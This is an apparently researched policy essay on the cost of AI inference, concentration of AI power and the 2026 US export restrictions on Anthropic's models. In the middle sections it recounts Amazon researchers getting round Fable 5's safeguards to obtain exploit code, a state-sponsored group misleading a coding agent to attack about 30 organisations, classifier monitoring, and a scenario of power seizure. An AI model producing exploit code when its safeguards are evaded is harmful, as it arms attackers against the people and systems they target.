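More chips would help, and supply is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, because newer chips are better suited to that work. Epoch AI has also argued that the chips now planned could support more agents than the United States has workers. This is consistent with the example, because such agents would need far less computing than a $1,000 worker. But keeping up this growth would eventually require more money than the world economy can spare, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

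Better models also keep coming out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best ones rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of matching any given score fell. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices have also followed very different paths for flagship, mid-range and economy models. The median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, but the most expensive model in the data, OpenAI's o1-pro, cost $150 per million input tokens. So by the time the $1,000 worker costs $50, a better one may cost $1,000 or more.

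Whether that matters depends on the job. A shop that needs its accounts done correctly gains nothing from an AI that could also do original physics. But a lawyer, a stock trader or a network defender may face an opponent with a better model, and cheap access to last year's model would then be little help.

### Who might be left out?

Ord expects access to become more unequal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. AI users were once in the same position, but OpenAI now charges ten times as much for the version that does the most computing. Ord also sees an advantage in high prices. If the first human-level AI costs more than human labor, safety researchers and policymakers could study it before it changes the economy. If it were cheap from the start, its owner could run it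 at a large profit and spend the money on chips to run more copies.

Epoch AI replied that the burden might not last, because the price of a given capability falls quickly. This is a good answer for ordinary work, where people would wait a few years at most. It is less convincing for lawyers, traders and others who compete directly with people who can afford more.

Ord's argument first appeared as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization. Other Forethought authors worry more about exclusive access. They warn that one company or government might have the only AI that can do research, and might use it to get far ahead of everyone else. A small group controlling such AI might even use it to seize power.

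The history of early computers is only somewhat reassuring about human-level AI, because the owners of those computers still depended on large numbers of people. Any of the thousands who worked on British codebreaking could have refused an order or, like the Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, told someone about the work. Carvalho argues that AI and robots would end this dependence, since wealth and military strength would no longer require a large population.

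High running costs make a takeover harder, because an owner with 4,400 AI workers could not replace an army or a civil service. But those workers could staff a very large research laboratory, so high costs protect less against a research lead than against a coup that relies on replacing large numbers of people.

A more hopeful view is that AI will develop as computers did after the mainframe, with small, cheap versions becoming available to everyone. The open-weight models that run on gaming PCs are good evidence for this. Windows on Theory accepts that today's AI systems resemble IBM's mainframes, but doubts that they will follow the same path, because they are getting bigger and moving into larger data centers. On this view, a decentralized future is possible only if people and legislators choose it.

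The difference from computing is smaller than that suggests. Supercomputers also kept getting faster after the Cray-1, so when PCs caught up with it, the newest supercomputers were still far ahead. It is less certain that last year's performance will be good enough with AI. Someone who bought a PC to write letters did not care how fast the weapons laboratories' computers were, but the owner of a small AI model might care a great deal how capable the large models were if they competed for the same jobs.

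### Would AI that improves AI break the pattern?

ENIAC's engineers had to design its successor themselves, and other engineers could read von Neumann's draft and do the same. If AI could do most of the work of AI research, the first company to have it could use its lead to make faster progress, to a far greater extent than any early computer owner could.

Ord describes one way this might happen, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The program started with a network that could judge a position without searching ahead. It then searched through possible moves, which took thousands of extra evaluations but produced better judgments. It trained the network to reach those judgments without the search, and repeated the process. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, it had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players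 were in the low 3,000s. Even with the search turned off, it played at a professional level.

If this worked for general AI, it would raise capability and cut running costs, so the expensive period might be short for the company that owned the system. Ord stresses that it may not work outside areas like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He adds that as of October 2025 no laboratory was known to have made it work with language models. In October 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet automate AI research. The next month Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

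Faster progress could widen the gap in ability between the leader and its rivals without lengthening the lead in time. Suppose company A gets AI that doubles its speed of research, and company B gets the same thing six months later. During those six months, A makes what used to be a year's progress. B then doubles its speed too and makes the same progress in the next six months. A is still six months ahead, but its model is now better than B's by what used to be a year's progress. If research kept accelerating, a six-month lead would mean a larger and larger difference in ability. For the lead in time to grow, A would have to slow B down, keep its methods secret, or use its profits to buy chips that B would otherwise have had.

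Chips may also limit how much research speeds up. Epoch AI has estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments, not for training the models it released. If the number of experiments a lab can run limits its progress, extra researchers help only by choosing better experiments. A $1,000-an-hour AI researcher would make the chip shortage worse, because it would occupy 400 chips that could otherwise run experiments. This is a fairly strong reason to expect costly AI to speed up research less than cheap AI would, at least until its owner found a way to run it for less.

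AI research could therefore break the historical pattern, but only if the owner of a capable model also had enough chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments, and rivals could not copy the results. The five largest chip owners and the developers that rent from them are the most likely to have enough chips. Stopping rivals from copying would be harder, because knowledge of how to build models has so far spread quickly enough to keep open-weight developers close behind. But a company could keep its best model for internal use, as Ord points out, and outsiders would then not know how far ahead it was.

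## How do the 2026 restrictions on AI models compare with the old controls?

The June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline was an export control, like the rules that once stopped sales of supercomputers. The old controls mostly restricted who could receive a machine, while the new one restricted who could use a model running in someone else's data center. This let the government act within hours, but it also cut off allies and Americans it had no particular wish to stop.

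### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused a wide range of requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refused much less, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

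At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

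Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, exempted a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. A third letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
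|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | Selected cyber defenders |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | General public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with more to follow |

### Was the model dangerous enough to justify this?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said that the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

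Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious this was. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a lot to lose, so its tests are not neutral evidence. But they were specific enough for others to check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly backed the company. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick for the government's technical evaluations and the criteria it had used.

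*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when to control a model. A government can control a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. The test Goodman and his co-authors proposed for supercomputers in 1995 was close to the first, because it ruled out controls on machines that rivals could get anyway. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that prompted the order would not justify controls under the 1995 test.

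By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was better than any other model, and than all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a method that removed them across the board, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said someone likely would eventually. Officials therefore had reason to worry, though the Amazon report did not show that anyone had found such a method.

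The best argument for acting anyway is that a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, so if it waits for proof it may act too late. Another worry is distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Recorded Future's *The Shift* suggests that controls on models could extend the controls on chips, because distillation reduces the computing power a country needs to build a model. A single source claimed that the White House suspected a group linked to China of having used an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with it.

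Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived. But the company objected to the lack of published standards and evidence. The case for giving the government this power is considerably stronger than the case for using it on June 12.

### What counts as an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a license without first making a public rule. The department had already used such letters to stop sales of AI chips to China. A chip crosses a border, but a model that answers questions over the internet stays where it is. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might have been controlling:

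- The model's parameters. These fit export law best, but customers never receive them. A control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff.
- Dangerous answers. Export law covers information that people need to develop or use controlled goods, which could include instructions for a cyberattack.
- Any use of the model by a foreigner. This is apparently what the order covered, and it has the weakest basis in earlier practice.

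Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that most members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

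The idea of restricting use by nationality dates back at least to the Reagan administration, when officials wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off the supercomputers at American universities. The universities resisted. Anthropic also objected to the 2026 restrictions, but it complied the same day.

Once a supercomputer was delivered, its seller could do little except withhold spare parts. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose AI systems stopped mid-task on June 12.

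### Checking the customer

In the 1970s, Western specialists visited Soviet computer centers and sent records of the computations to the US embassy. An AI company can monitor use more completely than any of those specialists could, and without sending anyone, because every request passes through computers that it runs or rents. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they happen and block the ones that look dangerous. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

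Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software, so the purpose of a request can still be as hard to tell as the purpose of a physics calculation at Serpukhov. To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming work. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. The classifier would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are made up, but any filter that looks for something rare has this problem.

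Customers can also lie about their purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming agent to attack about 30 organizations. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive security tests, much as the Russian weapons laboratory told Silicon Graphics that its computers were for environmental science. Anthropic caught the group by monitoring its own service, but only after a few of the break-ins had succeeded. Washington, by contrast, learned of the Russian computers when a minister boasted about them.

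Complying with the June order depended on knowing users' nationality, which is much harder to detect from a request than hacking is. Control Data knew who was buying a Cyber 172, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a foreign agent using a false name could look like any of them.

### Allies without a vote

Under CoCom, America's allies helped decide what to control, and each could block another's exceptions. They had no such role in the June 2026 order, which came without warning and exempted no country. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

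The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six were "quite annoyed and upset". The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. An earlier American embargo on France was aimed at its weapons designers, but the 2026 order affected hospitals and software companies in the same way as weapons laboratories.

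The Trump administration had also been encouraging other countries to buy American AI, and Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged that effort.

### The AI Diffusion rule and the chip controls

An earlier plan would have treated allies much better. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, much like the four tiers for supercomputers in the 1990s. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to advanced chips, countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none, and the rest faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The supercomputer rules had limited the speed of each machine, but a cap on total computing power makes more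 sense for AI because a buyer can connect thousands of chips into one system.

The rule also put the parameters of some closed models under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Doing that many would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic for an H100.

Like MTOPS, this measure was easy to calculate but would have gone out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model right at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the computing, and the rule would not cover the new model. The MTOPS limits had the opposite problem, because over time they covered more and more ordinary computers that nobody wanted to control.

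In May 2025, before the rule's main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it did not issue a replacement. The October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China remained in place. In December 2025 the administration loosened those controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement.

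In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) blame this instability on the government's failure to define the harm it wanted to prevent. They argue that officials therefore had no fixed standard and ended up bargaining over trade. Congress's auditors had made a similar complaint about the Clinton administration's limits on supercomputers. Gupta and Reddie also think that controls on computing power miss many military uses. Ukraine's army, for example, runs small AI models on chips about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200.

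Chinese developers trained good models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that enforcement has gaps and the gray market is growing fast. These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls can stop China from building capable AI. But the controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

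### How soon could users switch?

Despite American export controls, India had its own supercomputer within about two years and China had one within seven. In June 2026, how soon customers could find a substitute depended on what they needed. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and customers could also use models from OpenAI or Google. For the particular flaws in Amazon's report, substitutes were already available before the order was issued.

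Organizations that had relied on Mythos 5, the best model for cyber defense, had a harder time because they had no equal replacement even a month later. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the best open-weight model of its day at exploiting software flaws, 34 days after the order. But it was well behind the best closed models in the British and American tests, and Moonshot recommended running it on at least 64 chips.

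CEPA, a think tank, claims that the order pushed European and Asian customers toward Chinese open-weight models. That is plausible, but these models were already cheap and improving, so it is hard to know how much difference an 18-day shutdown made.

### Should allies plan to lose access?

Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cybersecurity and AI at the University of Surrey in England, think they should. They argue that the best models are becoming part of a country's defense against cyberattacks, and that the United States has now shown it can withdraw them in days and without notice. An ally could therefore lose its best defensive tools while attackers kept their access, because attackers can use open-weight models or open ordinary accounts under false names.

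They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been a US ally for decades. France's Plan Calcul was an earlier, less successful example of the same reaction.

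For most countries, Woodward and Rogoyski advise against trying to build a frontier model. Britain's best public supercomputer for AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend a cheaper kind of insurance:

- Use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries.
- Keep a copy of an open-weight model on domestic computers that can run it, and regularly practice switching to it. The computers would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
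- Negotiate with the United States for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies.

The stored copy matters because the fallback could itself be restricted. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 company founders and member companies wrote to oppose this, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a separate statement supporting open models.

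The June order may have been a one-off, since the government reversed it within three weeks and American companies need foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked once. There is some evidence for this. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. One shutdown is still weak justification for a large national program. But a tested backup would also help if a supplier went bankrupt or had a long outage, so the cheaper parts of the plan seem worthwhile even if Washington never issues such an order again.

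### The cryptography announcement

In December 2026 the companies themselves withheld dangerous information. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

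The government's warnings three days earlier had been confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from December 2. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

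Britain could not have made an announcement like this about the bombes or Colossus during the war, because Germany would have changed its ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI want people to stop using the weak cryptography, so they could reveal that the weaknesses existed and hide only how to exploit them. They urged everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods based on different mathematics, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The secrecy still makes defenders' work harder, because an organization that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first.

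The government's interests are more mixed. Britain wanted foreign targets to keep using a weak cipher, and an intelligence agency today might want the same. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government had the information to itself. But the NSA advised moving immediately to the new standards, which is some evidence that it put defense first.

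Announcing a discovery also helps rivals, even without the details, as news of the American test in March 1954 helped Soviet hydrogen bomb designers. Anyone searching for these weaknesses now knows that they exist, that AI can find them, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look.

The lead may be short in any case. The US Navy needed British methods to attack Enigma, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic found such weaknesses within months of each other without sharing help, so a third laboratory could probably do the same. But both companies are among the three largest users of AI computing power, so their success is weaker evidence of what a much smaller laboratory could do.

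Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argued against slowing this kind of research in Fortune on December 4. She supports careful disclosure, but thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can count on such discoveries staying in one country or a few laboratories. The companies cite this argument in their own defense, along with the older principle that people should trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

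The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If they are a few months behind, a pause would mostly delay the warning to defenders. If they are several years behind, a pause could give organizations more time to replace old systems before anyone found the next weakness. But the companies can't know which is true, because an adversary that had broken a widely used cipher would have the same reasons Britain had to keep quiet.
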